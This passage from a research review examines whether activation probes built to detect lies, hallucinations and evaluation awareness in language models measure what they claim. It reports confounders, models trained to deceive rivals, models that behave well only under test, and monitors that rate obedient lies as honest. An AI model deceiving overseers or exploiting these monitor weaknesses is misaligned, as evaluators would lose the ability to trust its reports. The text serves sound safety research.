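Testing on outside data showed that the pooled figure of 0.931 was inflated. Comparing it with the two within-hospital figures would have shown the same thing with less effort, because both are far lower. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, with a 95% range of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia.

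Two further experiments make it very likely that the classifier recognized the hospital, which these results alone do not prove. In the first, a network trained to name the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, although most regions of an image were enough by themselves. In the second, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, with the overall rate fixed at 5%. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

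Testing on outside data cannot reveal a confounder that the outside data shares. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a classifier for collapsed lungs might learn to detect the tube. It would pass a test at any hospital whose data included treated patients, but miss new patients who had no tube yet. Deception datasets may also share a confounder if they all obtain lies by telling the model to lie.

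### Task type in hallucination detectors

A language model hallucinates when it makes a claim that the facts or the documents it was given do not support. A hallucination need not be a lie, but many hallucination detectors read the model's activations, as honesty probes do. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines several such detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked the hallucinations.

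RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news, and writing descriptions of businesses from structured data in JSON format. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. The spurious correlation the team found is that a prompt containing JSON probably leads to a hallucination, so a detector can do well by recognizing JSON.

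To measure the effect, the researchers wrote a classifier that labels every business description a hallucination and everything else correct. They compared it with ReDeEP, a leading detector that estimates how much the model relies on the supplied documents versus its stored knowledge. They also trained logistic regression probes on the activations.

| Detector, on Llama-2-7B | Answers | Business descriptions | Summaries | Pooled |
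|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

ReDeEP's pooled AUROC is barely higher than that of a rule that doesn't use the response, and on business descriptions it ranks hallucinations below correct responses more often than not. The detection rates in the paper imply that the test set has 226 hallucinated responses, including 123 business descriptions, and 224 correct responses, including 27 business descriptions. Only 27% of the pairs of a hallucinated and a correct response therefore come from the same task. ReDeEP ranked about 55% of those pairs correctly, compared with about 80% of the pairs from different tasks. On the two other Llama models for which Dubanowska and colleagues give this breakdown, the pooled AUROC was again higher than the AUROC for any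 single task.

The logistic regression probe kept an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks, so the activations contain some information about hallucination beyond the task. This signal is modest and may be slightly overestimated, because the researchers report the best layer. Another logistic regression recognized JSON prompts perfectly from the activations. Any probe trained on all three tasks could therefore have used this cue, but the result doesn't show how much each probe relied on it.

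The researchers do not blame the dataset. RAGTruth's creators reported results for each task, and the problem arose when later papers combined them.

### Prompt formats and templates

Some probes are meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, since a model that behaves well only during tests would mislead its evaluators. Researchers usually train such probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The two also differ in layout, because benchmark questions often have four lettered answer options.

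Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, using benchmark questions and user requests of similar length. Another model rewrote user requests as benchmark items, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the original requests in a formal academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect, so the probe was evidently responding to layout rather than writing style.

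Devbunova also trained a probe on both contexts in both formats, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The share of rewritten requests classified as tests fell to 7.2%, and the share of conversational test prompts classified as tests rose from 0% to 100%.

This is weaker evidence of success than it appears. The conversational test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark called MuTual, and an opening line alone gives a reader little reason to suspect a test. A probe that identifies all of them has probably learned to recognize MuTual, perhaps by its short lines. The new design removed the layout confounder, but each of the four sources still had only one label. Devbunova tested the probe on a random portion of the same sources, so the source still perfectly predicted the label.

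Lie detection has the same problem when honest and false responses follow different system prompts, the hidden instructions that set a model's role. In the data from von Klinski and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B answered truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as characters such as a flat-earther. A probe could separate the answers perfectly just by detecting which system prompt was used. The researchers therefore ran a second test that placed both answers after the character's prompt.

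| Probe | AUROC with different prompts | AUROC with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, paired instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Cooney, asks "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Truth probe trained on simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Probe trained on DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 |

DolusChat is a dataset that pairs a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, so the label can't be predicted from the prompt. The same is true of the truth probe's training data. The probes trained on these two datasets barely changed, which suggests that removing a cue from the training data can stop a probe from relying on it. But losing a cue can only lower a probe's score to 0.5, the level of guessing. The first two probes scored below that, so some other property must have pushed their rankings the wrong way. That property could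 be obedience to the prompt, the likelihood of the answer or the character's beliefs.

Splitting the data by topic does not help if every topic uses the same template. In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a logistic regression probe was trained to detect Qwen2.5-1.5B's lies about one subject and tested on another. The subjects were geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each, and the AUROC was 1.0 for all six combinations of training and test subject. However, every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the fiction game would also have scored 1.0. Nyoma acknowledges that the template may explain the result.

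A later experiment in the paper changed the template. Nyoma trained probes on lies from a fiction game and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.873 when the training and test models came from the same family and 0.821 when they came from different families. The drop from 1.0 does not measure the template's effect exactly, because these probes used a different input, each activation's similarity to the activations from 48 neutral prompts. The result is still much better evidence than the split by topic, but the probes could be detecting an instruction to say something false, which both games contain.

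*Position* (2026) tests the reverse case, in which a response looks deceptive but isn't. It reports that Goldowsky-Dill's probes often raised false alarms on sarcasm, games where only wrong answers are allowed, and deceptive lines that the model was just translating.

### Checks that reveal a category cue

The simplest check is to report the AUROC for each category beside the pooled figure. To combine them, a researcher can average only over pairs from the same category:

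within-category AUROC = Σ *p*ₖ *q*ₖ *A*ₖₖ / Σ *p*ₖ *q*ₖ

This gives 0.5 for the probe that recognized only categories A and B, and 1 for the probe that ranked perfectly within C and D. It requires both lies and honest responses in each category. If honest responses always follow one system prompt and lies always follow another, there are no pairs to compare, and the researcher has to collect new responses.

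Another check is to test a classifier that uses only the suspected cue. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) notes that a correlation between a cue and a label may be real, since a disease can be more common in one age group. It recommends comparing the system with a baseline that uses only the correlated characteristic. Similarly, if a model does lie more when selling, a monitor can reasonably rate sales chats as more likely to contain lies. But an operator can do that without a probe, so the probe should be credited only with what it adds to the baseline.

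Developers often don't know which cue to suspect. For speech recordings, Ferrer and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the silent parts. If it can predict a speaker's illness from silence, the recording conditions must differ between patients and healthy speakers. A probe's developer could similarly train a classifier on the prompt before the model begins to answer. Success would show that the label can be predicted from the prompt, but it would not prove that the original probe relies on the prompt. Whether the model lies might also be settled before its first word. Sampling both honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt would remove the ambiguity.

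A baseline can also use the wording of the answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) scored answers in hallucination datasets by how closely their words matched a reference answer, without running a language model. On four datasets whose prompts contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer, this baseline achieved AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.98, including 0.98 on the popular HaluEval dataset. On two datasets where models had answered freely, it performed at chance.

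A score near 0.98 on HaluEval cannot show whether a detector is picking up hallucination or phrasing, because the baseline scores 0.98 and a perfect detector would score about the same. Hussain and Kantarcioglu go further than this evidence allows when they conclude that any detector scoring close to the baseline on such a dataset is picking up phrasing and not hallucination. On HaluBench, one of the datasets with free-form answers, supervised probes still reached 0.91, so the wording of the reference answer does not account for all of their success.

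On RAGTruth, the other dataset with free answers, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Dubanowska's probes did better there, even within tasks, possibly because Llama-2-7B was processing its own responses, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu's models were apparently processing responses written by older models.

Developers can also hold out whole categories, training on some and testing on others. When Dubanowska's team trained logistic regression on one RAGTruth task and tested it on another, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.56. *Rift* shows that the choice of what to hold out matters. Holding out a topic tests whether a probe depends on the topic, but checking whether it depends on the template requires a separate test.

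The last check is to balance the test set so that the suspected cues no longer predict the label. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, with a hip X-ray classifier that had an AUROC of 0.78. They built a series of test sets in which the patients without fractures resembled those with fractures in more and more ways.

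| Characteristics matched | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also hospital details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order | 0.52 |

The classifier did no better than chance once the patients were matched on everything. The hospital details alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, better than the image classifier did. But matching does not always hurt a good classifier's performance. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's fracture detector, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer characteristics to match.

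All of these checks except the test on silence require knowing the categories. Zech's team discovered only afterwards that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with black and white reversed. Their network could tell emergency patients from inpatients every time, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. Computing AUROC within each hospital would not have corrected for this difference.

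### A test of balanced labels

If category cues explain why probes fail on new data, removing them from the training data should help. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, using probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Correct and wrong answers may differ in length or phrasing, and an ordinary binary probe can learn those differences.

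The researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right.

| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Agrees |
| Correct | False | Disagrees |
| Wrong | True | Disagrees |
| Wrong | False | Agrees |

The four classes are equally common, and every answer is as likely to be labeled "agrees" as "disagrees". Neither the answer's length or style nor the added word predicts the label on its own, so the probe has to combine information about the answer with the added word to beat chance.

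The team trained small neural networks as probes on three models, using questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz dataset. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on HaluEval questions with the usual passages removed and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Each cell below gives the AUROC for a binary probe, followed by the AUROC for the four-class design.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
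|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.769, 0.759 | 0.654, 0.745 | 0.541, 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.752, 0.687 | 0.694, 0.710 | 0.642, 0.678 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.615, 0.732 | 0.607, 0.678 | 0.585, 0.573 |

The four-class probes had a higher AUROC than the binary probes in five of the six tests on new datasets, and averaged 0.05 higher across all six. On Gemma and Llama, the binary probes did better on TriviaQA and worse on the other datasets, as expected if they had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. Even so, the best AUROC on a new dataset was only 0.745.

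The improvement may come from the token each probe reads rather than from the labels. The binary probes read the last token of the answer, while the four-class probes read the added word. The added "True" or "False" may lead the model to assess the answer, and that assessment might be easier for a probe to read. Bhandari and colleagues suggest training a binary probe at the added word, which would separate the two explanations.

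The design also lets a probe score well by using a surface feature such as answer length. Suppose that 80% of correct answers are short and 80% of wrong answers are long. A probe could predict "agrees" when a short answer is followed by "True" or a long answer is followed by "False", and "disagrees" otherwise. It would be right 80% of the time using only the length and the added word. A linear probe could do this only if the model had already combined the two in its activations, but a neural network could combine them itself. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may be doing something like this.

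The linear probes in the study are less open to this objection. The best-fitted type had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA. The linear probes could also have benefited from a category cue, because the models sometimes asked which person or thing a PopQA question meant, and the automatic grader marked all these requests as wrong. They made up 22% of Llama's PopQA responses but less than 1% of its TriviaQA responses. Removing them and then comparing correct and wrong answers of similar length would show how much of the transfer comes from knowledge of the facts.

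## Construct validity: telling honesty apart from obedience, likelihood and persona

Balancing the categories in a dataset removes one kind of misleading cue, but a probe can still detect something other than honesty in a response. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named for. It is hard to establish for honesty because honesty usually occurs together with several other properties. Suppose a user asks whether the Earth is a globe, and the model answers "Yes".

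| Property of the answer "Yes" | The model is a helpful assistant | The model is playing a flat-earther |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | Yes | Yes |
| It is what the prompt calls for | Yes | No |
| It is the answer the model was likely to give | Yes | No |
| It matches the beliefs of the character the model is playing | Yes | No |

In the assistant's conversation, probes for all of these properties would give the same result, so only a conversation like the flat-earther's can show which property a probe detects.

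### Why cooperative conversations cannot identify a truth probe

Jayabahu designed a game in which a model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. This reduces the problem to two properties, the truth and the answer the task prescribes.

| Listener | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies and labels each one with the secret value. The prescribed answer matches the secret value in all of these conversations, so labeling by the prescribed answer would have produced the same training data and the same probe. Adding more conversations with allies cannot show whether the probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels perfect aliasing.

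The two interpretations make opposite predictions about rivals. Let *S*₁ be the probe's score on a random rival conversation in which the secret value is 1, and *S*₀ its score on one in which the value is 0. As a truth probe, it has

AUROC for truth = Pr(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ Pr(*S*₁ = *S*₀)

With rivals, the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the secret value is 0, so the two scores trade places:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = Pr(*S*₀ > *S*₁) + ½ Pr(*S*₀ = *S*₁)

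One of the two scores must be higher unless they tie, so the two AUROCs always add up to one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. A probe that detected only the prescribed answer would produce the same figures, so the 0.1 on its own doesn't show that the model has learned to hide the truth.

### Training on both kinds of conversation

To separate the labels, Jayabahu trained probes on conversations with both allies and rivals, still labeling each conversation with the secret value. The main test used Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu had rewarded for deceiving rivals until it gave every rival a false answer. Each question set a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so the letter in the answer did not reveal the value.

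At the model's final layer, the probe trained only on conversations with allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on new rival conversations across three training runs. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 in all three. So a linear probe could still recover the true value from the activations of a model that never told a rival the truth.

The second probe also had more training data, 700 conversations compared with about 350. Jayabahu did not compare the probes using equal amounts of data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from separating the labels. But too little data would normally push an AUROC toward 0.5, not toward 0, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal.

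Perfect aliasing does not always lead to a reversal. Jayabahu trained Llama-3.1-8B twice with different settings. One version lied to rivals consistently, and the probe trained on data from allies had an AUROC of 0.056. The other version gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.815. A researcher with data only from allies could not have predicted which result would occur.

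The game is also very simple, with a single-token answer and a prompt that states the secret value, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt instead of anything the model worked out. In a harder version, the model has to infer the value from a rule, such as 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. On a Gemma model told to deceive rivals, the probe trained on both kinds of conversation performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, whereas the value stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived rivals reliably in the harder version, so it does not replicate the main result.

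The remedy also needs labeled examples of deception, which a developer will not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

### Aliasing in paired instructions

Probes trained on paired instructions have a related problem, because their label records whether the prompt asked for deception. If researchers use the two instructions equally often, and the model lies at a rate *d*ₕ under the honest instruction and *d*ₗ under the deceptive one, this label agrees with whether the model actually lied in a proportion

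½ × [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₗ]

of cases. A model that never lies under the first instruction and lies 90% of the time under the second gives 95% agreement. A probe that detected only the instruction would look like an excellent lie detector.

Jayabahu tested such probes on inserted responses that stated no value and so could not be lies. The probes still separated the two instructions. A high AUROC on paired instructions is therefore evidence of lie detection only if the test also includes cases where the model disobeyed.

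### Fifteen personas and eight published probes

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for the same weakness in full-sentence answers. They wrote prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts: five from the real world, such as an astrologer, five from fiction, such as a Party member from *1984*, and five from history, such as a phrenologist. Each prompt described the character but did not say how to answer the questions.

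One of the researchers checked the material by hand, which left 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, truthfully as an assistant and falsely as the character, which gave 8,916 responses. The team tested eight published probes on these responses.

Goldowsky-Dill's paired-instruction probe and Cooney's follow-up question were among them. Both did worse than chance on Llama when the true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. In this test, the truthful answer is also out of character, contrary to the prompt and unlikely, as in the flat-earther's column above. A probe that relied on persona, obedience or likelihood would therefore tend to score the false answer as more honest.

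The probes may instead have failed because the truthful answer was inserted rather than written by the model in character. To test this, the team placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answer is the inserted one. Cooney's probe scored 0.991 and the paired-instruction probe 0.819, so inserted text alone does not cause the failure.

The same pattern appeared on the Gemma models and was sometimes more extreme. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe had an AUROC of 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.171 when both followed the character's prompt. An older paired-instruction probe, adapted by Goldowsky-Dill's team, fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3.

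Defining a lie by the character's belief instead of the default assistant's would flip every label and raise the AUROC of Cooney's probe on Llama from 0.328 to 0.672. The probe may match the character's beliefs better because a model playing a flat-earther also answers "Did you lie?" in character. Neither AUROC is high enough to make the probe a dependable monitor for users of role-play.

### Tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance

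The shared prompt changes three properties at once, so von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each. In each test, only the false answer, not the truthful one, has that property.

The likelihood test is a quiz about odd, even and prime numbers in which wrong answers earn points. After seeing 16 rounds, most of them answered wrongly, the model gives the truthful answer to a new question a probability of about 1%. A probe that scores likely answers as honest will therefore rank the lie as more honest than the truth.

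In the persona-belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt explicitly allows the reply to agree or disagree with this belief, so the model may answer either "13" or "42".

Each item in the compliance test is a sum to be answered in a required format. If the prompt requires square brackets and the sum is 7 + 6, the truthful answer is "(13)", which breaks the format, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it. Other items require round brackets, so bracket shape does not indicate which answer is truthful.

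The table gives AUROCs on Llama for six earlier probes and for a new one that the team designed.

| Probe | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, paired instructions | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Older paired-instruction probe | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney, asks "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
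| Trained on DolusChat | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Truth probe, simple facts in chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All six earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance, so on these items they generally rated an obedient falsehood as more honest than a disobedient truth. This is a serious weakness in an honesty monitor, because if an operator told a model to mislead its users, the monitor might score the lies as honest.

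However, the results vary between models. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032 on compliance for Llama, 0.989 for Gemma 3 and 0.355 for Gemma 4. The same training data can evidently produce probes that detect different properties in different models, so a developer would have to repeat these tests for each model.

Results on the three tests also only partly explain the persona failures. On Llama, the DolusChat probe had the lowest compliance score of any probe, yet it was the best of the earlier probes when both answers followed the persona prompt. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski's team concludes that other confounders probably remain. The tests may also be too narrow, since using the right brackets is a different kind of obedience from staying in character.

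### A probe trained to ignore obedience

The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. As in earlier truth probes, some statements are affirmative and some negated. Unlike them, it is also trained on questions that come with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, with "Yes" labeled honest and "No" deceptive. The wrong answer is both obedient and far more likely, so the probe cannot rely on obedience or likelihood to identify honesty.

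Perfect or near-perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. These scores show that the training removed the intended confounders. The persona results are stronger evidence because the training data contained no personas. When both answers followed the character's prompt, the probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4.

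A comparison of intermediate versions shows where the improvement came from.

| Version, tested on Llama | Same persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original truth probe, which reads the last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Reads the token that ends the model's turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Also trained in chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Also trained on instructions to answer wrongly | 0.975 | 1.000 |

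Most of the improvement on personas came from reading a different token. The instructions to answer wrongly contributed less on personas but accounted for nearly all the improvement on compliance.

The new probe was also weaker in some tests than the averages suggest. With the shared prompt on Gemma 3, its AUROC was 0.693 for a *Harry Potter* wizard persona, and the DolusChat probe had a higher average AUROC across the personas (0.934). The team studied only single-turn conversations and models of up to 70 billion parameters, and warns that the new probe may fail on untested confounders.

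One such alias remains in the dataset. The researchers discarded every question that the assistant answered wrongly, so the truth and the assistant's beliefs always match. The results therefore cannot show whether the probe detects truth or belief, and an honesty monitor needs to detect belief. A test would need questions on which the assistant is consistently wrong. If the probe detects belief, it should score the mistaken answer as honest and the correct answer as a lie.

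### Criteria for a probe of truth or belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four general criteria for treating something in a model's activations as a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the scores are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the scores are logically consistent and survive rewording. If "Paris is in France" scores as true, its negation should score as false.
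- Uniformity: the same method of reading the activations works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way it would rely on a belief, to decide what to write.

They argue that no single criterion is enough. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where "true" coincides with properties such as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". They can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. However, most Westerners' beliefs may be just as coherent as the set of true statements.

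Experiments confirm that this problem occurs in practice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that look for truth without labels or learn it from easy examples. On a dataset of political claims, most of them picked up a claim's political leaning instead of its truth, even though the prompt asked about truth. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

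Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, combine earlier proposals into five criteria.

| Criterion | Question for the probe | Closest criterion in Herrmann and Levinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Is it accurate on new examples like its training data? | Accuracy |
| Generalization | Is it accurate on other subjects? | Uniformity |
| Selectivity | Does it withhold judgment when the model can have no view? | None |
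| Manipulation | Does changing activations along the probe's direction change the output predictably? | Use |
| Locality | Does the change mainly affect the relevant words? | None |

The second list has no equivalent of coherence, although Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad plan to add a test of logical reasoning. The list's most useful addition for honesty is selectivity, which they tested using statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Standard truth probes often labeled these statements true or false with high confidence, even when they could abstain. One also gave confident scores to words like "the city of", which appear before the sentence has made any claim.

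A monitor with this fault would confuse guessing with lying. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for true, false and neither, and found that the directions for true and false were not opposites. This suggests that a single true-to-false scale leaves out something the model represents.

Models can satisfy some of these criteria reasonably well. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's list in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* and found strong accuracy in large models and moderate coherence. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, and changing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did.

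Neither list specifically requires a test in which honesty conflicts with obedience. A probe trained on cooperative conversations about a hundred subjects could be accurate and consistent across all of them and still detect the prescribed answer rather than honesty. A developer should therefore name the properties most likely to accompany honesty in the training data and test the probe on cases where each one conflicts with honesty.

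### Whether a probe needs causal evidence

Both lists include the question of whether the model uses what the probe detects. Medicine does not generally require a diagnostic marker to play a causal role in the disease. Doctors use PSA to follow prostate cancer and fever as a sign of infection, although neither causes the condition. A probe could likewise work by detecting a by-product of lying, as long as the by-product accompanied the lies the monitor had to catch and was rare in honest responses.

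Causal evidence matters because a probe can read information that plays no part in the model's behavior. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a probe's accuracy gives only an upper bound on the relevant information the model could use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) studied a model that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Swapping activations between inputs showed that only a few locations stored a particular piece of information in a way that affected the output, while probes distinguished much less sharply between locations.

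This distinction matters when the monitor is applied to an unfamiliar kind of lie. If a model has to use its representation of the truth to lie well, a probe of that representation has a good chance of working on new lies. A probe that detects a by-product of lying, such as activity caused by disobeying a prompt, could fail when the circumstances change because the by-product could disappear.

Intervention has worked most clearly on simpler properties. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes work on Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to find its representation of the board, edited the activations, and saw its predicted moves change accordingly. Truth is harder to test this way because the expected effect of an edit depends on the model's aims. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that more accurate beliefs help a deceiver as well as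 an honest speaker, but the two will say different things.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a large intervention study on 16 models and three datasets, 48 combinations in all. They stopped each statement just before the word that would make it true, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the last token's activations along a probe's direction, first toward true and then away from it. They measured how much each shift changed the log-probability of the correct ending and of random tokens of the same length. The effect specific to truth is

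(change in correct ending when shifted toward true − change when shifted away) − (the same difference for random tokens)

Suppose the shift toward true raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and the shift away lowers it by 0.3, a difference of 0.8. If the difference for random tokens is 0.2, the specific effect is 0.6. The researchers then divided each effect by the unexplained variation in the measurements and pooled the results. These figures are for the larger of two shifts.

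| Probe | Pooled effect | Combinations with a statistically significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average true and false activations | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine on the last token | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Earlier probe that separates truth from negation | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| The researchers' own probe | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

The last two probes had about the same causal effect, but the one that separates truth from negation was much worse at classifying statements. A strong causal effect therefore does not guarantee an accurate probe.

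The test has two weaknesses as evidence about truth. The researchers pooled absolute values, so a direction that made the correct ending less likely would also count as having an effect. They also compared the correct ending with random tokens, not with a plausible falsehood such as "Estonia". A direction that favored any sensible ending over random tokens could therefore pass, which would again confuse truth with likelihood.

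Jayabahu found an even sharper difference between how well a probe detects truth and how well its direction steers the model. The test used a Gemma model told to lie to rivals. When the secret value was 1, shifting activations along the direction of a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%. Using the direction of a probe trained only on conversations with allies moved it between 16% and 93%. The first probe still detected truth much better, so a developer who chose between them by steering power would have picked the worse monitor.

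A large effect also does not show exactly what a direction represents. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), a study of grammar, cautions that it is often impossible to ensure that an intervention changes only the property under study. Jayabahu notes a similar ambiguity in the steering results, because adding the same vector in every conversation could simply bias the model toward answering 1.

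An auditor who uses a probe to sort transcripts can reasonably do without causal evidence if the probe passes tests in which honesty conflicts with obedience, likelihood and persona. The case for requiring causal evidence is much stronger when a developer cites a low score as proof that a model does not believe it has a hidden goal. The developer would then need some reason to think the model relies on the representation when it answers questions about its goals, and an intervention on statements about cities is only weak evidence of that.

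## External validation: how probes perform on datasets they were not trained on

In external validation, a team runs a finished classifier, unchanged, on cases from a source that played no part in building it. These cases differ from the training data in many ways at once, including ways that nobody listed, so they can reveal problems that more targeted tests miss. Tests for obedience, likelihood and persona check only for confounders that a researcher has already thought of.

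### A sepsis model outside its developer's data

Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, built a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays but identified only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%).

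Even a good result at Michigan would have shown only how the model performed there during that period. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. Researchers can therefore describe how much a model's performance varies, but they can't declare the model validated once and for all.

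The same reasons apply to probes. Users and lies differ between services, teams use different chat formats and labeling rules, and developers keep updating their models.

### How far the test data is from the training data

Papers on probes often say that a probe "generalizes" without saying how different the test data was. It helps to separate four cases.

| Test data | What is new | Example | What remains untested |
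|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | The individual responses | Devbunova's test on other items from the same four sources | Any cue that runs through a whole source |
| Held-out category | The topic, style or type of lie | Nyoma's probes, trained on geography and tested on history | Templates and labeling rules that the categories share |
| New dataset from the same team | The scenarios and prompts | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test of paired-instruction probes on insider trading | The team's own habits and assumptions |
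| Another team's data | Also the people who chose and labeled the cases | The Epic model on Michigan's patients | Populations that neither team sampled |

A perfect score on a test from a higher row in the table can be weak evidence, as it was for Nyoma's probes on topics that shared a template.

Researchers also need to say whether they froze the probe or refitted it. von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt eight published probes from their recipes before testing them on persona data. This is a useful independent test of the recipes, but it does not validate any particular set of weights. Refitting is often the only option, because a probe's weights do not carry over from one model to another.

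### Negation and simple facts

The debate over whether probes transfer to new datasets began with truth probes. A later team reported that accuracy fell by roughly 20% when Levinstein and Herrmann tested an earlier team's probes on negated statements in 2023. A probe that tracks truth should still work on negated statements if the model understands the negation.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports much better results with very simple statements. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Accuracy was above 95% on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Transfer was worse in the smallest model, which suggests that larger models represent truth in a more general way.

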